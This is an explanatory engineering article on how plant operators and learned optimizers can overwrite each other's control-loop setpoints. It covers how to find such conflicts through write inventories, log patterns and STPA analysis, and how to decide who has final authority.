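# When plant operators and learned optimizers set the same control loops

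## Operators, control loops and the software that writes setpoints

Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works and data-centre cooling plants, run on control loops. Each loop is a small automatic controller that holds one temperature, pressure, flow or level near a target value, called the setpoint. A large site can have thousands of loops. Operators at a console watch them around the clock and adjust setpoints as feedstock, weather and orders change. In the past decade, some plants have added learned optimizers, software that uses a model or policy learned from data to calculate setpoints and write them directly to the loops, often every few minutes. Operators can still change the same setpoints, so unless the plant's engineers have decided whose changes take priority, the operators and the optimizer can inadvertently undo each other's changes.

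### Inside one loop

A steam-heated tank might have a temperature setpoint of 150 °C. A sensor measures the temperature in the tank, and control engineers call this measured value the process variable. The controller subtracts it from the setpoint to get the error, then uses the error to calculate how far to open the steam valve. This loop output is usually a percentage of full opening. The valve moves, the steam flow changes, the tank warms or cools, and the controller repeats the calculation, in many plants about once a second.

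Most loops do that sum by PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, traces the method to a 1922 proposal by Nicolas Minorsky and describes the output as the sum of three calculations on the gap between the current value and the setpoint. With *e* for the error and three tuning constants *K*, the standard form is:

output = *K*p × *e* + *K*i × ∫*e* dt + *K*d × d*e*/dt

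The proportional term responds to the current error. If the tank is at 146 °C, four degrees below its setpoint, and the constant is 2 per cent per degree, the term contributes 8 per cent of valve opening. The integral term adds up the error over time, so it keeps opening the valve for as long as the tank is too cold. If the valve cannot respond, the integral term keeps growing without effect, a fault engineers call windup. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the approach to the setpoint.

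An outside party can intervene in this loop at two points, the setpoint and the output. The loop's mode determines where each value comes from.

| Mode | Who supplies the setpoint | Who supplies the output |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | No one to any effect: the loop does not use it | The operator |
| Automatic | The operator | The loop's own controller |
| Cascade | Another loop in the control system | The loop's own controller |
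| Remote cascade | A supervisory computer | The loop's own controller |

In manual mode, the operator sets the valve position directly, so a steam valve set to 40 per cent stays there whatever the temperature does. The screen may still show the setpoint, but it has no effect on the valve. In some systems the setpoint follows the process variable so that a later mode change causes no jump. In automatic mode, the operator enters a temperature setpoint, such as 150, and the controller adjusts the valve to reach it.

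In cascade mode, a loop gets its setpoint from another loop. For example, the temperature loop's output can be the setpoint of a second loop, which controls the steam flow by moving the valve. The flow loop is then in cascade, and an operator who wants to choose the steam flow must first take that loop out of cascade. In remote cascade, a computer supplies the setpoint instead of another loop.

Makers name and divide the modes somewhat differently. NI, an instrument company, lists automatic, cascade, manual and out of service as the most common modes of function blocks, the units of control software inside networked field instruments. Each block has fields for its target, actual, permitted and normal modes. The target mode is the one somebody has asked for, and the actual mode is the one the block is in. The two can differ, since NI's advice is largely about devices that fail to reach their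 target mode. An optimizer that reads only the target mode could therefore count a loop as available when the loop has dropped to a simpler mode and is no longer taking the optimizer's setpoints.

Not every optimizer uses remote cascade. An integrator can instead have the software write to the ordinary setpoint of a loop in automatic, the same number that the operator types. The mode on the screen then doesn't show that a computer is involved, and without further arrangements each new value replaces the one before it, which engineers call "last write wins".

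### The layers above the loop

A distributed control system, or DCS, runs the loops and the operators' screens. The product page for Yokogawa's DCS, *CENTUM VP*, lists its three parts as human-machine interfaces, field control stations and a control network. The loops run in the field control stations. The console is a separate machine that sends values to them over the network, and a supervisory computer can send values too. The controller will treat values from the two sources alike unless the engineers have made them distinguishable.

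Plants used supervisory software to write setpoints before they used machine learning. This software is usually advanced process control (APC), which, as Yokogawa explains, uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and supplies setpoints to the PID loops in real time. Yokogawa adds that APC copes poorly with nonlinear reactions and changes in the machinery, though the company sells a competing product. A learned optimizer usually takes the same position as APC, above the loops and beside the operator, but its model has a different origin, which affects how easily an operator can guess what the software will write next.

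Many optimizers run outside the DCS and connect to it through OPC, a family of standards for exchanging data between industrial systems from different makers. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) describes Yokogawa's learned controller as a lightweight agent that communicates with the existing control system over OPC.

The safety system sits below all of this and is separate from it. Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes interlocks, which prevent a start-up unless certain conditions hold, from the safety instrumented systems, emergency shutdown devices and fire protection that work alongside the DCS. These can stop equipment whether an operator or an optimizer chose the setpoint. But they are poorly suited to resolving conflicts over setpoints, because they act only when conditions are close to dangerous. An optimizer and an operator can spoil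 a batch or waste steam for hours while staying well within the limits that would trip a shutdown.

### One optimizer cycle

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) gives the clearest public description of what an optimizer does between one write and the next. The software for cooling Google's data centres runs in the cloud and repeats the following sequence every five minutes.

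The software takes repeated snapshots of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors. For each snapshot, deep neural networks predict how different combinations of possible actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The software estimates its confidence that each of the billions of possible actions is a good one and drops those that score low. From the rest, it chooses the actions that minimise energy use while satisfying safety constraints. It sends them to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again before carrying them out.

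Gamble and Gao use the word "actions", which is broader than "setpoints". Operators had earlier learned from the software to spread the cooling load over more machines, so an action may well include choosing which equipment runs. In a chemical plant, the actions would mostly be setpoints, and the steps are the same: read, predict, choose, check, write, and wait.

The optimizer cycle, the interval between successive writes, determines how soon the optimizer can overwrite an operator's change. A five-minute cycle runs 288 times a day. If the optimizer rewrites a setpoint every cycle, an operator's change made at a random moment lasts two and a half minutes on average and five at most. By then the underlying controller has recalculated its output hundreds of times, so the plant has begun to move towards the operator's value when the optimizer replaces it. None of the six steps by itself checks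 whether a person has changed a setpoint since the last write. A plant has to add that check or give operators another way to override the optimizer, as Google did by letting them leave AI control at any time.

Control cycles can also be much shorter than five minutes. In February 2023, Yokogawa launched a service for edge controllers, which are small industrial computers that sit close to the equipment. It supports cycles as short as 0.01 seconds. At that speed, the software would replace a value typed by an operator before the operator could see it take effect.

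### Advice and direct control

An advisory system shows its calculated setpoint to an operator, who decides whether to enter it, while a closed-loop system writes the setpoint itself. Conflict between operator and software is therefore mainly a concern with closed-loop systems, since only the operator writes setpoints when the software is advisory.

COMPAS, a system at the chemical company Evonik Oxeno, is a current example of the advisory kind. It is in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, according to a November 2026 article in Evonik's magazine. One of its jobs is the energy-intensive separation of 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of similar molecules. Operators of such plants tend to keep a safety margin on purity, which uses extra steam. The COMPAS team simulated more than a million operating scenarios with conventional physical models and trained AI models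 on the results, so an answer that once took hours now takes seconds. Operators see the recommendation on a dashboard and make the final decision. By Evonik's own figures, steam use per unit of product fell by around 6 per cent in the first applications, and carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than 8.8 per cent.

The weakness of advisory systems is the work they create for operators. Google's system began in 2016 by making recommendations, and the operators told its developers that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get the savings without entering the values by hand, so Google gave the system direct control. This had already been running for months when Google announced it in August 2018. Gamble and Gao report that its improvement over historical performance, measured as energy used per unit of cooling, rose from 12 per cent at launch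 to around 30 per cent nine months later. The operators' request is understandable, since nobody wants to review and enter new values every five minutes through a night shift. It is also a reason to expect that some advisory systems now in service will become closed-loop, so that software and operators both write setpoints to loops that only operators used to set.

Closed-loop systems differ in whether they write a loop's setpoint or its output. Yokogawa separates AI that enters setpoints for loops already under PID or APC from AI that sets the manipulated variable, such as a valve position, where no automatic control existed before. In the first case, the PID controller still adjusts the valve to meet the software's setpoint. In the second, the software has taken over the job an operator did in manual, so any conflict between the software and the operator is over the output itself.

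### How far direct writing has spread

In the best-documented chemical plant with a learned controller, the controller writes outputs. The plant is a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, that produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR Corporation owned the business when the project began in August 2020, and ENEOS Materials has run it since April 2022. The column has to separate two substances with similar boiling points while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow can quickly upset it. PID control and APC had both failed to automate the task, so experienced operators judged the valve positions and entered them by hand.

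By Yokogawa's account, the team built a simulator from the plant's design data and used it to train a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns a control policy by trial and reward. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* puts the number of learning trials at about 30. The team then ran the model against past operating records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions satisfied them. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a further advisory stage, in which operators reviewed the recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The software got direct control only after that stage, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. Operators could stop it and return to running the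 column through the DCS.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the software controlled the column for 840 consecutive hours. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption in March 2023, after nearly a year of testing, and reported that the same model had stayed in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The vendor's best-known figure from the project is a 40 per cent cut in steam and carbon dioxide. The baseline for that figure is the steam that manual control had used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total steam use.

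Yokogawa reports that during the 35-day trial operators needed only to monitor the column, with basically no human intervention. This is good evidence that the software could run the column. Despite the trial's length, it gives little evidence about who controls the loop when an operator disagrees with the software's setpoints, because by this account that hardly ever happened.

Other sites have followed. At ENEOS Corporation's Kawasaki refinery, an AI system that the company developed with Preferred Networks began continuously operating a crude oil distillation unit in January 2024. Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024) reports that the system monitors 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time. In October 2025 Aramco and Yokogawa announced that they had commissioned several AI control agents at Fadhili, a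 major gas facility in Saudi Arabia. Together the agents run a unit that uses an amine solvent to strip acid gases from natural gas. First measurements show that the unit uses 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), which notes that a detailed evaluation is still to come.

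These are a handful of plants, and the companies involved chose to publicise them. The latest step could bring AI control to more plants. Yokogawa announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) that the new release of its DCS, on sale from 19 November 2026, would include AI functions as standard. The announcement's English title calls them "AI Control and AI Estimation". The control function uses the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as the Yokkaichi column. The estimation function is a software sensor that infers a concentration or a product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows.

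Le Fil IA reports that Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. That figure is a loose upper bound on the market, because a plant still needs the new release, a simulator good enough to train on and a process that would benefit enough to justify the work. But it no longer needs a separate integration project, which was presumably a large part of the cost.

The new release also moves the software inside the control system. Earlier agents wrote to the DCS from outside, but R7.02 runs an "AI control block" in the field control station, next to the PID loops, and the operator monitors it from the usual console as if it were one of them. Plants most need to know how the operator takes that block out of control, which the Le Fil IA article does not explain. (The article is a summary that software agents wrote and published without a human reading it first, so it is a weak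 basis for any design decision.) It quotes the Yokkaichi production team as saying they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation, but that team had spent years with one column and two valves. A plant that buys the block should ask Yokogawa whether it has a manual mode like a PID loop's, what the valve does when the operator stops the block, and who can restart it.

### Two ways to collide

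In the first kind of conflict, the optimizer overwrites the operator's setpoint. Suppose an optimizer on a five-minute cycle writes to the temperature loop of the tank described earlier. At 10:02 the operator sees the product darkening and lowers the setpoint from 150 to 145 °C. At 10:05 the optimizer, whose model has no measurement of colour, writes 150 again. The loop accepts it and the tank warms up, but the operator has moved on to another screen and believes that the tank is cooling.

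The second begins when the operator switches the loop to manual, perhaps because the valve is sticking, and fixes the output at 40 per cent. The optimizer keeps writing setpoints to the loop, first 150, then 152 and 155 as it detects too little response. The setpoint has no effect in manual, so the tank does not react and the screen may show nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the optimizer sets the neighbouring loops as if this one will reach its setpoint, and whoever returns the loop to automatic may start it at a temperature that no person chose.

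## Finding the setpoints that have more than one writer

Both kinds of conflict need a setpoint that more than one party can write. Engineers can find most of these setpoints on paper, before the optimizer goes live, by drawing up an inventory of writers:

1. List every setpoint that the optimizer can write.
2. For each setpoint, list every other writer, such as the operator, start-up and batch sequences, predictive controllers, other loops and maintenance tools.
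3. For each writer, record how often it writes and which mode the loop must be in for the write to take effect.
4. Record what happens when two of them write to the same setpoint, and how somebody established that.

The first step includes every setpoint an optimizer can write to, even those its configuration doesn't name. The configuration might name twelve setpoints while the account the optimizer uses to reach the DCS has permission to write to every loop on the unit. The unnamed loops count because a software update or a mistyped loop name is enough to make the optimizer write to one of them.

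In the second step, rare writers are harder to find than frequent ones. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives a typical example from a building, where a schedule program, a facility manager making a manual change and a service technician may all try to control the same object. A year of event logs will show the first two but may miss the technician. In a refinery that last started up two years ago, a year of logs will miss the start-up sequence. So engineers also need to search the control system's configuration for every reference to the setpoint and ask the people on each shift what they use.

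Two kinds of writer are easy to overlook. One is the DCS itself, if it uses setpoint tracking, which makes the setpoint follow the process variable while the loop is in manual. The other is an indirect writer, such as an optimizer that sends a target to a predictive controller, which then writes the setpoint. The optimizer belongs on the list even though its name never appears beside the setpoint in the log.

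Suppose the temperature loop of the steam-heated tank has the name TC-101. It is in automatic mode and holds 150 °C, and the optimizer writes to its ordinary setpoint every five minutes. Its inventory might look like this:

| Writer | How often it writes | Mode needed for the write to take effect | What happens if another party has just written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A few times a shift | Automatic | The operator's value replaces the other, until the optimizer's next write |
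| Learned optimizer | Every 5 minutes | Automatic | The optimizer's value replaces the operator's, with no message |
| Start-up sequence | Every minute during a start-up | Automatic, which the sequence selects itself | The sequence and the optimizer overwrite each other until the start-up ends |
| Old predictive controller | Every minute when running; now off, but still has write access | Automatic | It would replace every other value within a minute if somebody restarted it |
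| Engineer's configuration tool | A few times a year | Automatic; in manual, the value waits for the return to automatic | Loading a saved configuration restores an old setpoint |

The predictive controller's one-minute cycle is realistic. Boder, a consultant with 39 years in industrial control, writes in *Switching off* that such software can adjust a process every minute. The fourth row shows why the inventory should include writers that are currently switched off. A plant that replaces one optimizer with another may well leave the first one's access in place, and nobody will notice until it runs again.

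"Unknown" is an acceptable first entry in the last column, because manuals often don't cover the case of two writers and the people who configured the loop may have left. An engineer can usually find the answer in a few minutes on a loop that is out of service by writing one value from the console, writing another from the optimizer's account, and then reading the setpoint.

### Last write wins

For TC-101, every entry in the last column means that the last write wins. The clearest published statement of this rule concerns BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment such as chillers and air handlers, so it is directly relevant to data-centre cooling but less so to a refinery.

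Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, a guide from a company that sells BACnet tools, explains that all devices on a BACnet network are effectively peers, so any device or program can write to another's writable properties. If a property is commandable, BACnet resolves conflicts by ranking the incoming values by priority. Properties that are writable but not commandable have no such mechanism, so the last write wins.

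It is not always obvious which class a setpoint belongs to. The present value of an output object, such as the command to a valve, is always commandable. For the value objects that typically hold setpoints, the manufacturer decides. Chipkin recommends checking whether the object also has properties named Priority_Array and Relinquish_Default, but warns that these suggest the value is commandable without guaranteeing it. The last resort is the device's documentation, though the guide implies that this may not help. *Priority assignment*, part of a chiller manual, does help. It lists the objects for setpoint configuration separately from the commandable ones, which suggests that the last write wins for that chiller's setpoints. The same manual describes another silent reversal, in which the chiller's software restores the previous value if somebody writes to a read-only one.

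Commandable properties can also have conflicting writers. If two devices write at the same priority, the later command replaces the earlier one. A write with no specified priority gets the lowest, so two writers that both omit it will share that priority. Siemens documents a less visible version, in which two BACnet objects represent the same point in a controller. When both receive commands at the lowest priority, the last command takes effect. An inventory that lists objects by name would miss this conflict because it would show two setpoints with one writer each. The inventory should therefore have one entry for each physical setpoint, however many names it has.

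Neither writer gets an error message when one overwrites the other's value. According to Chipkin's *BACnet WriteProperty Service*, a device answers a successful write with a simple acknowledgment. If the operator enters 146 °C and the optimizer writes 150 °C three minutes later, both writes succeed and the device acknowledges both. A record of successful writes, whether the optimizer's or the operator's, is therefore no evidence that the values stayed in place.

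Under this rule, the party that writes most often controls the setpoint most of the time, regardless of the plant's written procedures. The optimizer has a steady advantage over a person, who has other things to do. The old predictive controller in the table would have the same advantage over the optimizer, because it would overwrite each of the optimizer's values within a minute.

### How much of an operator's change gets through

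TC-101 shows how little a short-lived change can achieve. Assume that the tank's temperature approaches a new setpoint at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, with a time constant of 10 minutes. After a time *t*, the fraction of the change that has happened is:

fraction = 1 − exp(−*t*/10), with *t* in minutes

After 10 minutes this comes to about 63 per cent, and after 30 minutes to 95 per cent.

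In the earlier case of the darkening product, suppose the operator lowers the setpoint from 150 to 146 °C at 10:02, three minutes before the optimizer's next write. In those three minutes the tank completes 1 − exp(−0.3) = 0.259, or about 26 per cent, of the change. It cools by about 1 °C, to 149.0 °C, instead of the 4 °C the operator wanted. The optimizer then returns the setpoint to 150 °C, and the tank begins to warm again. A real tank also has some dead time before it responds, which under the same assumptions delays the dip without changing its depth.

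Three minutes is slightly better than average luck. If the operator makes the change at a random moment, the time left before the next write is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 minutes. The average fraction is then the integral of the formula over that interval, divided by its length:

average = (1/5) × ∫₀⁵ [1 − exp(−*t*/10)] d*t* = 1 − (10/5) × [1 − exp(−0.5)] = 1 − 2 × 0.393 = 0.213

On average, about 21 per cent of the change happens, which is 0.85 °C out of 4 °C. Putting the average wait of 2.5 minutes into the first formula gives 22 per cent, which is slightly too high because the response slows as it proceeds. Even an operator who enters the value immediately after an optimizer write gets only 39 per cent of the change.

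These figures depend on the ratio of the optimizer cycle to the loop's time constant. With the same five-minute cycle, a flow loop with a time constant of 10 seconds would, on average, complete about 97 per cent of a change. Its operator would easily notice the flow reach the new value and then go back. On TC-101, the operator sees the temperature start in the right direction, as it would in any slow loop, and then stall, and could naturally blame the steam valve. Slow loops therefore deserve attention first, because their operators are the least likely to notice an overwrite and report it.

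### Signs of conflict in the plant's records

Operators who do notice will often enter the value again. Suppose the operator of TC-101 returns to the screen two minutes after each overwrite and types 146 once more. The event log and the temperature would then run as follows:

| Time | Source of the write | New setpoint | Tank temperature at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Operator | 146 °C | 150.0 °C |
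| 10:05 | Optimizer | 150 °C | 149.0 °C |
| 10:07 | Operator | 146 °C | 149.2 °C |
| 10:10 | Optimizer | 150 °C | 148.3 °C |
| 10:12 | Operator | 146 °C | 148.6 °C |
| 10:15 | Optimizer | 150 °C | 148.0 °C |

Four signs of more than one writer appear together here. The setpoint moves in a sawtooth pattern, the operator keeps entering the same number, and the sources in the log alternate. The operator's entries also come at irregular times, while the reversals fall exactly on the optimizer's five-minute schedule.

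The tank temperature is a poor guide to whether a setpoint has more than one writer. If the setpoint kept jumping by 4 °C for an hour, the temperature would settle into a ripple between 147.4 and 147.8 °C. An engineer who reviewed only the temperature would see what looks like a well-controlled loop, even though neither the operator nor the optimizer had asked for that temperature.

To search a whole plant, engineers need something to count in each loop. Control Station's *When Operators Become the Controller* (2026) proposes counting operator interventions, which it defines as mode switches, setpoint changes in automatic mode, and manual output changes. It recommends ranking loops by this count and treating a high figure as an early warning, instead of studying operators' actions only after an incident. Control Station sells loop-monitoring software, so it has an interest in the measure,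 but the definition is simple enough to apply without buying anything.

A high count can also have causes other than a write conflict. Control Station lists several, including poor tuning, sticking valves, noisy measurements and loops that disturb one another. The pattern of entries helps to separate them. Operators tend to nudge the loop's output repeatedly when a valve sticks, whereas in a write conflict they re-enter the same setpoint because something keeps removing it. A more specific search would check, for each operator setpoint entry, whether a different source cancelled at least half of the change within one optimizer cycle. All three of the operator's entries for TC-101 in the table would qualify.

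That search will still miss conflicts, including some of the longest-lasting ones. Many optimizers can move a setpoint only a limited amount in one cycle. If the limit for TC-101 is 0.5 °C, the optimizer raises the operator's 146 to 146.5 at 10:05, 147 at 10:10 and so on, until it reaches 150 at 10:40. No single step looks like a reversal. The tank cools to about 147.6 °C by 10:20 and then starts to warm again, when the operator has probably stopped watching. To find this pattern, the search has to compare the operator's value with the setpoint an hour later. Some matches won't be conflicts, because the operator may have wanted only a temporary change, and the quickest way to find out is to ask.

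Plants often keep long-term history as averages, which can hide even an abrupt overwrite. In the example above, the setpoint spends three minutes of every five at 146 °C and two at 150 °C, so its ten-minute average is a flat line at 147.6 °C. The log may also not show the source of a setpoint change. In a 2008 reply to a reader's question, Chipkin said that the BACnet specification did not require devices to track the source of commands and that the company had never come across one that did. Newer equipment may differ. If a device doesn't record the source, engineers can find it by capturing the network traffic. A DCS log won't distinguish the optimizer's changes from engineers' changes if they share an account.

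Operators can also restrict an optimizer by tightening its limits, which setpoint records do not show. Boder describes a call to an oil refinery where a large optimization scheme on a catalytic cracker had been switched off for quite a while. Over time, the operators had tightened the upper and lower limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures that the software could adjust, until it had almost no room to change them. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with predictive controllers of this type, and he has also seen it at petrochemical plants.

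Boder recommends training and discipline so that operators resist the temptation to tighten limits. That is reasonable if they don't understand the software, but the same article lists good reasons to distrust it, including a missing constraint that matters to operators and a model that no longer fits the process. An operator who sees the product darken, and whose setpoint never lasts, may find that tightening a limit is the only way to control the software. The reviewer should therefore check the history of limits as well as setpoints, and ask for the reason behind any limit that has narrowed steadily. Boder's account comes from one consultant's experience with conventional predictive control. Operators seem likely to do the same with a learned optimizer that accepts their limits, perhaps more so because its reasoning is harder to follow.

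The optimizer can also conflict with the operator without changing the operator's setpoint, by moving neighbouring loops to work around it. An inventory with one entry per setpoint will not show this conflict.

### Analysing the conflict with STPA

An inventory shows who can write to a setpoint, but not which conflicts would do harm. Engineers can identify the harmful ones with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Older methods mostly look for components that fail, while STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed. The overwritten setpoint is an example, because the console, the loop and the optimizer all did what their designers intended.

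The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. A loss can be anything the plant's owners find unacceptable, including a spoiled batch. The analyst then diagrams the control structure, with controllers above the things they control, commands running down and feedback running up. In the third step, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. In the fourth, the analyst works out the scenarios that could cause those actions.

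Drawing the diagram may be enough to expose the problem. In the handbook's conventions, height represents authority. If the operator and the optimizer both have arrows down to TC-101 and neither has one to the other, they are parallel controllers of a shared process. Leveson and Thomas say this arrangement can be useful, for example when several people should each be able to abort an operation without asking permission, but they warn that it invites confusion over responsibility and wrong assumptions about what the other controller is doing. They include controllers that can send conflicting commands to one component, with no way to detect or resolve the conflict, among the flaws a diagram can reveal.

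An unsafe control action has a fixed form with five parts: the controller, the type of action, the command, the context and the hazard. The type is one of four. The controller fails to give a needed command, gives one that is harmful in the context, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The context must be the true state of the plant, not what a controller takes it to be. With the hazard H-1, "the plant holds product at a temperature that degrades it", two unsafe control actions for TC-101 are:

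- UCA-1: The optimizer provides a setpoint of 150 °C to TC-101 while the product in the tank is degrading at that temperature [H-1].
- UCA-2: The operator does not stop the optimizer's writes to TC-101 while those writes are returning degrading product to 150 °C [H-1].

The loss scenario for UCA-1 starts with missing feedback. The optimizer has no measurement of the colour that led the operator to enter 146 °C, and the setpoint it reads back doesn't show that a person chose it. It still calculates 150 °C as the best value, so it writes that. In a variant, the software compares the setpoint with its own last write, but its designers assumed that any difference meant a failed transmission, so it sends the old value again.

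In the scenario for UCA-2, the operator wrongly believes that 146 °C is still in force. The overwrite raised no alarm. When the operator last looked, the temperature had fallen by a degree, as it should in the first three minutes, and then another unit needed attention. Better training would not help much here, because the screen never showed that another writer had changed the setpoint.

The operator's original entry of 146 °C was the right command at the right time, so STPA classes it as a correct command that the system did not carry out properly, rather than as an unsafe control action. The handbook's list of causes includes conflicting commands from other controllers and an incorrect priority scheme. *Introduction to STPA*, a set of tutorial slides (Thomas, 2020), includes a similar prompt, in which the analyst fills in why the equipment ignored an operator's command that it received.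 For TC-101, the reason is that the last write wins.

The analyst then turns each unsafe control action into a requirement by reversing it. UCA-1 becomes the requirement that the optimizer must not send 150 °C to TC-101 while the product is degrading at that temperature. The optimizer can't measure degradation, so a practical version would forbid it to overwrite a value that an operator has just entered. The *STPA Handbook* also requires analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work or may not suit the situation. UCA-1 therefore stays on the list even if the tank has a high-temperature trip, which wouldn't protect product that spoils at 150 °C anyway.

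Basic STPA examines one controller's command at a time, so it can miss a conflict between the two commands to TC-101. Each command can look harmless by itself. A setpoint of 150 °C is good on most days, and an analyst who does not already suspect a conflict may never think of the context that makes it bad.

*Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (Placke, 2014), a master's thesis at MIT, addressed this gap for control systems that end up in one machine but that different teams may have developed without coordination. Its method guides the analyst through the unsafe control actions already found for each system to look for possible conflicts between controllers. In its first application, to three driver-assistance systems in a car, the method identified conflicts that would have prevented the three from operating successfully in the field.

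*Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA* (Placke, Thomas and Suo, 2015), published the following year, gives Auto Hold, Engine Idle Stop and Adaptive Cruise Control as examples of the systems involved, which act on the brakes, the engine and the car's speed. It looks for unsafe combinations of actions rather than single unsafe actions, and presents a way to find them without working through every possible scenario. This matters in a plant because there can be many combinations to check. The five writers in the inventory for TC-101 can each write or not write in a given interval, which gives 32 combinations for one setpoint, before counting the order in which they write.

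The evidence for the method is encouraging but narrow: a case study by its own developers, in cars, where the conflicting controllers were software. Later researchers included people more fully. Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, added guidance on four ways in which coordination can be flawed, and compared the results with an official hazard analysis of unmanned aircraft in shared airspace. The extended method gave additional insights into hazardous scenarios. Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, developed a procedure for finding gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority, with an algorithm to keep the number of combinations manageable. Applied to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the procedure found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had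 missed. Both researchers were also testing their own methods, and aircraft are very different from distillation columns. But the problem has the same structure, since two parties have authority over one process in each case.

This later work's treatment of order is the part that best fits TC-101. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) has the analyst ask what happens if one controller starts or ends an action before the other does. On TC-101, an operator's entry is lost when the optimizer writes after it, so 146 °C typed just after one write takes effect but lasts only until the next.

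## Deciding who has final authority

On TC-101, the newest setpoint stands because nobody configured anything else. To replace that default, a plant has to decide in advance whose setpoint stands when the operator and the optimizer disagree, because an operator on a night shift can't wait for a meeting to settle the disagreement.

Neither the operator nor the optimizer has authority over the safety system. If an independent trip shuts off the tank's steam at 170 °C, for example, neither may bypass it or raise its limit. The plant only has to decide who has final authority in the ordinary range below that limit.

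### Four rules and three disagreements

There are four basic rules to choose from:

- Operator priority: the operator's value stands until an operator releases it.
- Optimizer priority within clamps: the operations department sets clamps, which are fixed upper and lower limits on the values the control system accepts from the optimizer. Between them, the optimizer's value stands. For TC-101 they might be 140 and 155 °C.
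- Temporary operator priority: the operator's value stands for a set time, such as an hour, and then the optimizer resumes.
- Consent for large moves: the optimizer makes small changes by itself but needs an operator's approval to move the setpoint by more than, say, 2 °C.

Three disagreements over TC-101 illustrate the differences. In the first, from the earlier example, the product is darkening, no sensor measures its colour, and the operator is right to choose 146 °C. In the second, the operator reads a laboratory result for a different tank and mistakenly enters 146 °C when the product is fine at 150 °C. The cooler product is too thick for the next unit, which uses extra steam to reheat it. The third is about cost. The optimizer calculates that 152 °C is the cheapest setpoint because the reaction runs faster, but the operator prefers 148 °C because a hotter tank fouls its heating coil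 and has to be cleaned sooner.

| Rule | Darkening product | Misread laboratory result | Disagreement about cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator priority | 146 °C stands and the product is saved | 146 °C stands until somebody notices the mistake | 148 °C stands, whether or not it is cheaper |
| Optimizer priority within clamps | 150 °C returns within five minutes and the product spoils | 150 °C returns within five minutes and the mistake costs almost nothing | 152 °C stands |
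| Temporary operator priority | 146 °C stands for an hour, then 150 °C returns unless the operator renews the change | The mistake lasts an hour unless the operator renews it | 148 °C stands for an hour, then 152 °C |
| Consent for large moves | 146 °C stands if the operator refuses the move to 150 °C | The request may prompt the operator to check the result | The optimizer has to ask before it moves from 148 to 152 °C |

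Optimizer priority within clamps does badly on the darkening product because 150 °C is a normal value. The plant could let the operator lower the upper clamp to 146 °C. That would give the operator final authority, but a narrowed limit tends to stay narrow after the reason for it has gone. At the refinery Boder visited, the optimization scheme had been left with almost no room to adjust anything. If only an engineer can change the clamp, the operator's only option at night is to stop the optimizer altogether. Clamps are still worth having because they restrict what the optimizer can do when nobody is watching, but they can't settle a disagreement between the operator and the optimizer when both values are within the limits.

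A time limit on an operator's hold reduces the harm from the operator's mistakes, but it doesn't depend on how long a fault lasts. If a bad delivery of feedstock is darkening the product, the darkening may continue for the rest of the batch, but after an hour the optimizer will overwrite the operator's setpoint again. How long a hold should last and what warning should come before it ends are separate design questions.

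The effect of the consent rule depends on how the plant measures a large move. If it measures each step separately, an optimizer limited to 0.5 °C per cycle, as in the earlier example, can go from 146 back to 150 °C without approval, because no single step exceeds 2 °C. The plant should therefore measure the distance from the last value that a person entered or approved. The optimizer can then reach 148 °C in four steps but needs approval for the fifth. The tank still ends up 2 °C hotter than the operator intended, which may matter. The plant also has to treat an unanswered request as a refusal. Otherwise, a change could go through because the operator was busy with another unit and didn't see the request.

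### How often the operator has to be right

Operator priority looks weakest when the operator is mistaken, but a mistake may be cheap compared with cancelling a correct change. Let *p* be the share of operators' overrides that are right. Let *R* be the hourly loss when the plant cancels a right one, and *W* the hourly loss when it lets a wrong one stand. Letting overrides stand costs less on average when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to:

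*p* > *W* / (*R* + *W*)

Suppose spoiled product costs €5,000 an hour and unnecessary reheating costs €50. The threshold for letting an operator's change stand is then a 50 / 5,050 chance that the operator is right, or about 1 per cent. Even if operators were wrong 98 times out of 100, the plant would still do better by letting their changes stand.

The threshold would be higher if the cooler product could set solid in a pipe. A wrong override might then also cost €5,000 an hour, and operators would have to be right more than half the time. The threshold is also about 50 per cent in the disagreement over cost, because a wrong choice either way loses a few euros an hour. An optimizer with current steam prices may well choose better than the operator there, unless its model leaves out coil cleaning.

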